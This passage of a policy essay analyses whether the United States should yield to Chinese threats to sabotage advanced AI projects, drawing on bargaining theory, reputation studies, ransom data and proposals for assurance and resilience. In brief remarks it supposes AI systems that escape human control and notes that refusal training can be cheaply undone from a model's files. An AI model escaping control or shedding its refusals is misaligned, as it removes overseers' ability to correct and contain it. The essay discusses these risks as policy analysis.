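| Effect of gaining 10% of the territory on the chance of winning | Yearly demands | Outcome |
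|---|---|---|
| None | 10% in the first year, then nothing | 60–40 split |
| 5 points | 1.8% at first, then steadily less | Close to a 70–30 split |
| 10 points | 1% every year | Total loss after 50 years |
| 20 points | 0.5% at first, then steadily more | Total loss after about 26 years |

If the territory has no military value, the stronger bargainer takes one large slice and stops, because the gain doesn't make it any stronger. If the territory does have military value, the victim is less willing to give up any of it, so the first demand is smaller. But each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Whether the demands ever stop depends on how quickly the victim weakens, which Fearon relates to whether military conditions favour defense or attack.

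In the lower two rows the threatener keeps demanding more, so the third premise holds, but the fourth is false. The victim eventually loses everything, but each demand is just small enough that accepting it is no worse than going to war. By conceding every year, the victim does exactly as well as if it had fought in the first year. The threatener gets the whole gain from avoiding war, because in this version it makes the offers.

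Fearon finds that resisting is better when the threatener cannot make its demands small enough. This can happen when territory cannot be divided, or when a small concession would suddenly make the threatener much stronger militarily. For example, if giving up land on its own side of a river would let the threatener reach its capital, a state would rather fight while it still holds the river, even though both states would be better off if the threatener could credibly promise to stop there.

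Powell uses Czechoslovakia at Munich as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power. The land Germany gained contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 without a battle. Giving a rival the means to start an intelligence recursion might cause a similar jump in the rival's power, while an apology or a payment would not.

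Conceding may also help a country that is rearming faster than its opponent, because it may be better able to fight later. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* rejects the traditional view that British policy in the 1930s was a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler, and defines appeasement as a way to avoid war at least in the short term. In December 1937 Britain's military chiefs warned that they could not foresee a time when their forces would be strong enough to face Germany, Italy and Japan together. Treisman quotes this warning as evidence that Britain had other reasons to concede besides misjudging Hitler.

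### What opponents learn from past behaviour

The second premise assumes that governments pay attention to whether an opponent has backed down before. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubted this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examined crises before the First World War. He argued that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by someone's character and behaviour they like by the circumstances. So when an opponent backs down, as they wanted, they think it had no choice and don't conclude that it will back down next time.

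Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied what German leaders said about Britain and France before the Second World War, and what British and American leaders said about the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuban crises. These leaders judged threats mainly by the current balance of forces and the interests at stake. Hitler did tell his generals in August 1939 that his enemies were "little worms" he had seen at Munich, but Press thinks Hitler's main reasons for expecting them to stay out of Poland were military.

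Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this research in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argue that the contrast between reputation and interests is misleading because observers partly learn what a country cares about from what it has done. For instance, if Britain gives up a territory without a fight, other governments may conclude that the territory was never important to it. They would then describe their reasoning in terms of British interests, even though they had inferred those interests from Britain's past behaviour.

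Studies of crises, like studies of past attacks, leave out the governments that deterrence has already stopped, and leaders who were not deterred have little reason to mention their opponent's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used statistics on when disputes begin. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges than countries that had stood firm. In *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), they also mention research on separatist rebels, which found that governments that make concessions face more challenges than those that hold firm.

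This is fairly good evidence for the second and third premises, but it doesn't prove that the concessions caused the challenges. Decline may cause a country both to back down more often and to face more challenges. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but researchers cannot measure everything that a rival government knows.

According to a reply in War on the Rocks, a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but it is too simple to claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. In a 1997 review of the evidence, Paul Huth concluded that past behaviour matters most in later disputes with the same adversary or in the same region. On that view, an American concession to China over AI would affect China's next demand more than Iran's.

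American governments have sometimes assumed a much broader effect. A 1965 Defense Department memo, cited by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Treisman argues that leaving would have revealed little, because almost any rational government would have left a war that had become so costly.

Observers can also draw different lessons from the same retreat. According to Treisman, Soviet leaders did not conclude that the United States lacked resolve after it withdrew its marines from Beirut. Osama bin Laden later called the withdrawal a sign of American softness.

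### How often coercive threats succeed

Nuclear states do not appear to extract concessions more easily than other states, though one might expect powerful states to do so if concessions led to endless demands. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examines more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to make another state do something. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no sign that nuclear weapons made these threats more effective.

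The low success rate suggests that states often resist even when the threatener is far more dangerous than they are. That makes it less likely that one concession to a nuclear power would lead to a long series of successful demands. But the threateners may have asked for things that any state would be reluctant to give up, and a state that can get what it wants quietly doesn't need to make the public threats that such a data set records. The cases are also weak evidence about sabotage, because sabotaging a computer network is much less risky for a state than carrying out a nuclear threat.

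Sechser's earlier article *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers a reason why strong states often fail at coercion. Their victims resist the first demand because they know a strong state could easily make another. A state making a threat could reduce this fear by making the threat harder to repeat. For example, if China demanded inspections of American AI projects and offered to accept the same inspections of its own, the United States would have less reason to expect more demands.

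### Evidence from ransoms

Kidnapping provides better data than conflicts between great powers because it happens much more often. *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, compares groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions, and estimates how terrorists' success in negotiations affected the number of later kidnappings. From 2001 to 2013, these successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was between 26% and 57%.

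These increases are substantial but much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where a concession tripled the chance of a new demand. If a concession instead raised the chance by 87%, from 20% to about 37%, and later demands stayed at 5, conceding would cost about 7.6 in total, while fighting would still cost 20. For an individual government, the case against paying would then depend on larger demands, a longer series of them, or what the kidnappers do with the money.

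Paying a ransom can also endanger others, because kidnappers spend the money on weapons and recruits. A government that pays may save its own citizen but leave other countries facing a richer terrorist group. Similarly, one state's concession to a saboteur could encourage attacks on its allies' AI projects, and the conceding state may have little reason to consider that risk.

A strict refusal to pay does not necessarily stop kidnappings, though. In a 2018 review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Brian Michael Jenkins found little convincing evidence that the policy deters kidnappers. Kidnappers often want publicity or political influence, which they can get without a ransom. The number of kidnappings also depends on how many Americans are within reach and how well local police catch kidnappers.

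The two findings are compatible. Paying may encourage kidnappers who want money, even if refusing to pay has little effect on those who want something else. Kidnappers also may not know a hostage's nationality when they choose a victim, or may not believe the government will keep its policy. A policy of refusal can discourage a threat only if someone considering a threat takes the policy into account.

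### A policy of never yielding

Some decision theorists defend a stricter policy of refusing every threat, even when refusing clearly means a larger loss at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it became public. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly whether he would pay, and she starts the program only if he would.

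The blackmailer sends the letter only to someone who would pay, so a person who would refuse never receives it and loses nothing. This holds even though paying $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million seems the obvious choice once the letter has arrived. In the argument about reputation, resisting a threat helps in later rounds. Here, a policy of refusing prevents the first threat, so it would be worth having even if there were only one round.

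The victim's policy has this effect only if the threatener can predict it. Suppose a threatener gains 5 when a victim yields and loses 10 when it has to carry out the threat because the victim refuses. The threat is worth making if the victim is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If 80% of states would yield and the threatener can't tell which ones, it expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 by threatening any of them, so it threatens them all. A state that never yields then loses 20, the loss from a fight in the earlier example, while a state that yields loses only 5.

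Now suppose that the threatener's spies correctly judge whether a state would yield 90% of the time. Only 31% of the states they describe as unyielding would yield, so the threatener does not threaten them. A state that never yields faces a threat only when the spies misjudge it, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. A state that would yield faces a threat 90% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With these numbers, never yielding is the better policy if the spies are right more than 80% of the time.

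Governments are much harder to predict than the victim in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. A president can announce that the United States will never yield to threats of sabotage, but that president or a successor may still give in when one arrives. A record of refusing threats would make the policy easier to predict, so reputation matters here. The chain-store model also suggests that even a small chance of facing an unyielding opponent can discourage threats if many encounters remain.

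Better prediction doesn't help against a state that would benefit from carrying out its threat. The desperate state in the earlier example gains 50 by sabotaging its rival's project if the rival does not retaliate. It might offer to hold back in exchange for a concession, but it would attack even if it had no way to communicate a demand, so refusing to yield doesn't remove its reason for attacking. Likewise, a state that demands a slowdown in AI development may see sabotage as a way to protect itself as well as a way to apply pressure.

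A threatener may also ignore its victim's policy because it has committed itself to punishing every refusal. If the victim has committed itself to refusing, the threat is then carried out. A government could reduce its average loss in such cases by sometimes yielding. In the example with the spies, a threat is not worth making against a state that is known to yield less than two-thirds of the time. A state that yielded 60% of the time would therefore deter the same calculating threateners as one that never yielded, provided they knew its policy. Against a threatener that ignored its policy, it would lose 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 on average instead of 20. However, a foreign government would find the 60% policy much harder to verify, because a single concession would disprove a claim that the state never yields but would reveal almost nothing about whether it yields 60% of the time.

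## Whether slowing AI development under threat is giving in

Suppose China tells the United States to slow its most advanced AI projects or lose them to sabotage. If the United States slows down because of the threat, it has made a concession. But unlike a ransom, a slowdown might benefit the country that agrees to it, and the country that demands it may be acting only out of fear.

### Who is coercing whom

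Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and that this pursuit could count as an act of war. They see a rival that threatens sabotage as trying to preserve some balance of power.

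The two sides are partly answering different questions. Threatening a state until it stops a running project is compellence, whether or not the threat is justified. A police officer who orders an armed man to drop his gun is coercing him, and most people think the officer is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need to show that the threat is justified, which depends on the project being a bid for dominance. But a country might build advanced AI to cure diseases or make money instead, and its rival would struggle to tell the difference from outside.

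Current norms favor the RAND critics. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments see training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defense, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the danger. Opinions of the Osirak raid did change in Washington. After the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid. But a government deciding whether to attack can't count on such approval ten years later.

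The answer affects what a retaliation pledge would protect. If Rehman and colleagues are right, the pledge defends legitimate work against extortion, and there is little reason to exclude any project. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a pledge that covers an intelligence recursion protects an aggressor by threatening anyone who resists. Such a pledge might also attract less support abroad. Sanctions on China would hurt more if Europe and Japan joined them, but they might not want to punish China for stopping a project that frightened them too.

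Rejecting the threat of sabotage does not commit anyone to retaliation or to racing. Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mueller, writing with Frelinger, wants an AI industry that can withstand an attack, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress.

China's demand can give some evidence of its motives. If China asked the United States to forgo a recursion and accepted the same limit, fear would be a plausible explanation. If it kept racing, it would look more like it was using sabotage to take the lead. Delaney thinks sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would probably make the United States escalate, so China may have to limit itself for its threat to work.

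A state also has a weaker claim to self-defense when the harm it threatens has nothing to do with AI. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, gives an example. China might threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it couldn't tell which projects to sabotage. It might therefore threaten something else, such as American banks, until the United States let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this blackmail and says that states have reason to resist it, but that a worried state might have no better option short of war.

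### Whether the threat would stop a determined racer

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its program whether it halts or is attacked. This may understate the problem. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it, and a delay may not matter much to a state that hopes to gain lasting dominance.

In an invented example, an American project is worth 100 if it finishes undisturbed, and China has an 80% chance of destroying it. The United States gets nothing if it halts the project and 20 on average if it continues, so it continues. The threat would make halting the better choice only if successful sabotage inflicted a loss of more than 25 on top of the loss of the project, since 80% of 25 is 20.

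Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful if it steers a state away from the most dangerous methods. Suppose the United States could give up recursion and keep an AI program worth 40. It would accept, because continuing is worth only 20 on average. But if Abecassis is right that sabotage only delays the full project, leaving it worth 70, then continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76, and the United States would reject any offer that left it with less.

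Sabotage could still do harm beyond delaying a project. Delaney notes that China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The United States could end up with a finished model that its armed forces didn't trust. Abecassis also accepts that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop them even when continuing would be better on average. Fear of what a rival might build could instead push them to continue.

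A threat might even make a state go faster. Mazarr argues that a state could prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival struck, which would give it a reason to hurry.

A retaliation pledge can also make a bargain harder to reach. If a pledge cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 80% to 20% in the earlier case where sabotage destroys the project, continuing becomes worth 80. The United States would then reject the offer of 40 that it would have accepted without the pledge. People who want the project to continue will see this as a success, but those who wanted a slowdown may find that the pledge has ruled out a deal that would have spared both countries the risk of war.

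### Halting alone

People who favour racing see a one-sided halt as the worst choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent this view with a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States does not race** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

With these payoffs, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoffs leave out dangers that threaten even the winner. Racing makes it more likely that developers lose control of AI, that someone misuses it to seize power, or that a frightened rival starts a preventive war.

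They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but a rough adjustment shows how the argument works. Suppose each country that races creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. If both race, each gets 2 − 3 = −1. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and the other gets −1.5. Racing is now better only if the other country races, so the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If the danger from each country's racing lowered payoffs by more than 2, the United States would do better to hold back even if China raced, because the danger it added to itself would outweigh its gain from racing.

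*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It calls for the United States to improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race. Mazarr similarly says that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. However, if China were threatening sabotage, it would probably be more alarmed than these sources describe, and might be more inclined to race.

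A longer halt would weaken the United States more. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind. If China kept its pace, a six-month halt would erase the American lead, and a longer one would put China ahead and make its next demand harder to refuse. The United States would keep its chips and engineers, so it could start again, but it could not recover the lost time. Restarting might also provoke the attack that the halt was meant to prevent.

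Halting right after an ultimatum would show China and other observers that the threat had worked. Delaney suggests that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race visibly in the first place. It would still be yielding, but without a public retreat. However, a country that stops racing visibly may be continuing its project in secret, and China might find a suspected secret project more frightening than an open one.

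### Slowing down together

In a mutual slowdown, China has to give up some of what it asks the United States to give up. This limits what China gains from the threat and gives other countries less reason to make similar threats. Delaney thinks the United States could still achieve most of its objectives if both countries survived as major powers, so it would have much to gain from negotiating.

The terms of a slowdown determine whether it weakens either side. Suppose the United States has 500 units of computing power for advanced AI and China has 100. If both cut their computing power by half, the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage, but if both accept a limit of 100, it loses that advantage. China would probably call the first arrangement unfair, and the United States the second.

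Each country also has to verify that the other is complying. Delaney says that without confidence in the other's compliance, each would feel pressure to break the agreement first. Abecassis would set limits earlier in the process, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, because these are easier to monitor than progress in AI research. Such limits would also delay useful AI, and they could be harder to reverse, since a country can switch idle chips back on much faster than it can build a chip factory. But if both countries can resume quickly, each has less warning when the other cheats.

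Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could help an agreement to halt AI development, because they doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts unless they could detect violations and stop them. A retaliation pledge that covered every project would undermine the agreement, because the United States would be promising to punish China for enforcing terms that both had signed. The pledge could exclude any project that inspectors found in violation.

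Wildeford and Delaney warn that critics might portray negotiating in response to a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail, even if the United States ought to negotiate. Such criticism could prevent a good agreement, while antiwar feeling could push the United States into a settlement it ought to refuse.

The United States and China are still far from an agreement to slow AI development. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*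 reports that Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions that same week. VOA also reports that Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although one Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development.

### Slowing down for safety reasons

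Delaney points out that the United States might yield but say it was holding back because of its own worries about safety. This might even be true. If the United States would have slowed down without China's threat, slowing down after the threat is not a concession. If it refused to slow down merely because China had demanded it, that would also give China control over American policy, since China could keep the United States racing by threatening it.

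Other governments would still have to guess the reason for a slowdown. Suppose that, out of 100 threatened governments, 40 would slow down for safety anyway and another 30 only because of the threat. If all 70 gave safety as their reason, an observer would see a 43% chance that any one of them had given in. A government could make its explanation more convincing by publishing, before any threat, the test results that would cause it to slow down and the conditions for resuming. If it then resumed when developers met those conditions, despite Chinese objections, observers would have more reason to believe its explanation.

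At the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a separate explanation helped the United States hide a concession from the public for years, although Soviet leaders knew about it. In October 1962, the Kennedy administration secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. American officials already considered the missiles obsolete, which was another reason to remove them, and the government denied that there had been a deal.

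China, too, would know that it had threatened the United States, so explaining the slowdown on safety grounds would do more to protect the president from critics at home and threats by other countries than from another Chinese demand. That weaker protection against China is a serious limitation if Huth is right that past behaviour matters most in later disputes with the same adversary.

A one-sided slowdown for safety reasons uses up the lead just as quickly, but the United States gets something in return if its researchers use the time to make AI safer. It could also choose narrower restrictions that cause less delay, such as forbidding AI systems to run research without human supervision. It could resume when its own conditions were met, without negotiating with China. The main risk is that a leak reveals the safety concerns to be a pretext. Other countries would then learn about the concession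 and have less reason to believe the next American warning about safety.

### How the choice depends on values

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about whether to slow down, because they rank Delaney's three futures differently. He calculates the value of each of the two peaceful ones, an American race and a joint slowdown, by multiplying the chance of making superintelligence safe by how good the resulting future would be.

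An example shows how these judgements interact. Suppose someone values a safe future led by the United States at 100, a safe shared future at 70, a future after nuclear war at 20, and a future in which humans lose control of AI at 0. They think there is a 60% chance of making AI safe during a race and a 75% chance with more time, and that refusing carries a 10% chance of nuclear war. Refusing is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 56, while bargaining is worth 0.75 × 70 = 52.5. The table below changes one judgement at a time.

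| Changed judgement | Refusing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 52.5 |
| 20% chance of nuclear war | 52 | 52.5 |
| 50% chance of making AI safe during a race | 47 | 52.5 |
| Shared future worth 80 | 56 | 60 |
| Shared future worth 50 | 56 | 37.5 |

The decision also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be. If the chance of war is 20% but the future after it is worth 40 instead of 20, refusing is again worth 56 and becomes the better choice.

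People who would refuse often think sharing the future with China would be a great loss. Wildeford and Delaney say that accepting MAIM could lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. The example also assumes that the bargain holds. If there were a 10% chance that cheating would destroy the bargain and leave nothing of value, bargaining would be worth only about 47. Refusing also might not carry a high risk of war, because a pledge to retaliate might prevent the attack if China believed it.

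People willing to bargain may think that more time would greatly improve the chances of making AI safe, or that losing American dominance would not be so bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring complete domination. If it wouldn't, the United States has less to gain by refusing to bargain. Delaney notes that someone who thinks AI is almost impossible to make safe without a long pause might want to force the United States to slow down, even if this involved some missile strikes. Someone who fears that MAIM would lead to nuclear war might put avoiding escalation first.

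Refusing might also lead to prolonged low-level sabotage rather than an uninterrupted race or a war. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay expects the two countries to keep sabotaging each other in this way, delaying superintelligence by a few years at most. Researchers would gain some time without an agreement, but they would have to use it while their governments were hiding and defending their projects.

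The answer also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a country's interest in racing from the moral case for racing, which depends on everyone's interests. Someone in India could suffer from a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI without gaining much from an American victory, so they might want the United States to bargain. Someone in Taiwan might be much more worried about what China would do with its share of the future.

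## Assurance and resilience alongside the threat

Both threats and bargains work better if China has less to fear from waiting and less to gain from attacking. The United States could reduce the fear through assurance, by convincing Chinese leaders that it would not use superintelligence to crush their country. It could reduce the gain through resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

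### How much smaller the threat can be

The desperate state in the earlier example put its chance of disempowerment at 90% if it waited and 40% if it attacked. Suppose these are its estimates of the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, and that the state is certain the United States would use that advantage to crush it. As before, attacking gains the state 50 and retaliation would subtract 40.

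| Measure | What an attack gains | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | No chance is high enough |
| Assurance halves the chance that the United States would crush China | 25 | 63% |
| Resilience halves the effect of an attack | 25 | 63% |
| Both | 12.5 | 31% |

An attack would probably change American intentions, which the table treats as fixed. Suppose assurance has convinced China that a dominant United States would crush it only half the time, but China expects to be crushed for certain if it attacks. Waiting then carries a 45% chance of disempowerment and attacking a 40% chance, so attacking lowers the risk by only 5 points. If resilience also means that an attack lowers the chance of American dominance only to 65%, China is 20 points safer if it waits, and the United States needs no threat. This depends on China believing the assurance.

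### Restraint as Patell and Guest define it

China fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to end another country's independent existence. Restraint is a decision not to do this even when AI would make it easy. Unlike a mutual slowdown, it doesn't require the United States to slow down or share its lead.

The hardest case is if China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against China. Patell and Guest think China is probably much less certain. For example, it might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined probability is 15%. Halving the last probability would lower the total to 7.5%, which may be enough to prevent an attack. China may also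 expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until then.

### Signals that an aggressive government could copy

A government can try to prove its intentions by paying for them. Patell and Guest borrow a classification of costly signals from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the government pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? |
|---|---|---|
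| Sunk cost | Now | No |
| Installment cost | Later | No |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise |

Tying hands and sunk costs, discussed earlier, are ways to make threats believable. Quek also describes installment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, and reducible costs, such as a bomb shelter, which costs money now but limits a state's losses if it fights.

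Sunk costs are a poor way to make promises of restraint credible. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 60 by overriding China's interests, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 80, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 60. It can therefore match anything the restrained government would do, and China can't tell which kind of government it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

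The other two signals can work because they change what the United States would gain by breaking its word. If trampling China brought a penalty of at least 60, even the aggressive government would have no reason to do it. Both kinds of government would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so China still couldn't tell which kind it faced, but it could expect neither to trample it. In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands reveals a government's intentions only in the unusual case where an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than be bound.

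Ordinary reputational damage is unlikely to reach 60. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited. Other governments punish broken promises by withholding cooperation later, but a country that had escaped everyone else's power might not need it. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still do the country some harm, since ruling as a hated hegemon is worse than leading by consent, but probably not enough to make the promise believable on its own.

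### Changes in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest name two obstacles that affect every signal. One is the "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country with superintelligence. If the United States stood to forfeit assets worth 5% of its annual output and its economy then grew tenfold, those assets would be worth 0.5% of its output.

The type shift problem, described earlier for threats, is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Suppose the promise carries no penalty big enough to bind an aggressive government, so China is relying on American goodwill. China would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled. In Patell and Guest's model, China waits only if it thinks the United States has at most a 20% chance (20 ÷ 100) of turning aggressive. If each new administration has a 10% chance of being aggressive,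 there is a 27% chance that at least one of the next three will be, which is too high for China to wait. China may also suspect that the prospect of dominance would change American leaders, none of whom has ever held such power.

RAND's model of mutual restraint has the same problem. As AGI seems to get closer, only penalties that affect what a state receives after AGI arrives can still deter cheating. RAND recommends developing such penalties early, while ordinary detection and punishment can still enforce them.

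### Taking the option away

A government could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing radically new weapons, or that have those abilities but refuse to use them against another country's sovereignty.

Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model's files can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. China would have to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no systems it didn't know about, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. A harmless-looking research system might invent something that the armed forces could use to overpower China without further help from AI. A system that refuses might still help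 build a successor that doesn't. Developers could require each generation to pass the limits on to the next, but locking in an AI system's behavior would make mistakes much harder to correct.

Three more speculative devices would limit the government's options from outside:

- **Escrow.** The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the moment it attacked.
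- **Active shields.** These are weapons built so that they can't start a war, for example missiles that disable themselves on entering Chinese airspace. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool their sensors.
- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the loss of something valuable, such as power to military data centers. The UN sanctions on Iran had a similar design, since they returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

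Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these today, and they don't claim that it should.

Patell and Guest's near-term proposals are weaker but more practical. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The Pentagon could give up its power to share some information about secret AI-derived weapons only with the leaders and a few staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but would need to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an attack by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition. New rules could also alarm China by suggesting that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. They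 hope that several measures together might reassure China even though no single one would.

### Whether restraint is itself a concession

Patell and Guest argue that restraint benefits the United States itself, though some people will object to any concession to adversaries, even reassurance. A preventive war with a great power would do the United States great harm even if it won, so they think giving up the ability to overpower China is worthwhile if it makes such a war less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

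This is a good answer to the view that any benefit to China must be a loss to the United States, but a less complete answer to the argument that yielding invites more threats. The United States would not be yielding to a threat if it adopted restraint on its own initiative, but if it did so a week after a Chinese ultimatum, other countries might conclude that threatening it works, however sensible the policy was. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that better ways of making commitments could help adversaries extract commitments that the United States ought to refuse. For instance, a country holding American chips in escrow might threaten to seize them over a trade dispute.

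### The Rideout strategy

Assurance is meant to change what China expects from American success. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy aims mainly to make the United States able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not disrupt technological progress, and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons before those weapons encouraged aggression. Frelinger and Mueller model this on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

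In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says most of the argument holds for any advanced AI, whether or not it is a single general system. Frelinger adds that fears about AGI are partly self-induced, and that governments can easily misunderstand each other because these fears concern the future.

An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says the strategy also includes hardened, dispersed and duplicated facilities, protection for key personnel, an intelligence center for AI, and an agency to develop countermeasures quickly. The critique is a weak source for these details, but some of its objections don't depend on its reliability. It argues that if AI began to improve itself very fast, a country that had merely "ridden out" the transition might only have postponed its own irrelevance. That is a serious problem for a country that expects to come second,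 but it matters less for the leader's purpose of surviving sabotage.

The critique also says that Frelinger and Mueller claim Rideout would be cheap, which it doubts because duplicate facilities use money, chips and engineers that could otherwise advance the technology. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives some idea of the scale, though it covers power grid failures as well as attacks and does not estimate the cost of Rideout. It calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing by 2030, but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. If these figures are roughly right, guards, walls and better network security cost far less than ensuring that enough computing power is left after an attack. Demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, so companies have little reason to keep any in reserve.

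Some resilience measures might cost very little until the country needed them. In the model of physical strikes described earlier, pooling the surviving hardware under one developer offset much of the delay. Congress could authorise this pooling in advance for use after an attack. But the law would let the president give nearly all American computing power to one project, and China might see it as the legal groundwork for a crash program.

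### Mazarr's alternative to threats of sabotage

Mazarr combines assurance and resilience in a proposal he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and AI accidents, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The most important part is resilience. The United States could hide, disperse, harden, duplicate and actively defend its AI facilities, and make society in general more resilient through better-protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and public training.

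He argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries made by AI still have to pass tests, and new products still need factories. World dominance would then not be settled in any single month, and neither side would have an obvious moment to strike. The greater danger would be a series of separate harms from criminals, terrorists and AI systems that escape control, and bombing a rival's data centers would not prevent them.

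If Mazarr is right about this, China has less to fear from waiting and is easier to reassure. He concedes that this could change if leaders came to believe that a single threshold would decide everything. His proposal would then be much harder to make work, because a promise not to attack is least reassuring to a government that thinks it is about to lose everything.

Mazarr wants the United States to keep enough different means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape it. He thinks peace held in the Cold War because each side could strike back after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike routine. A retaliation pledge would fit easily with his view, since a country can consistently promise not to attack others' projects and to respond if they attack its own.

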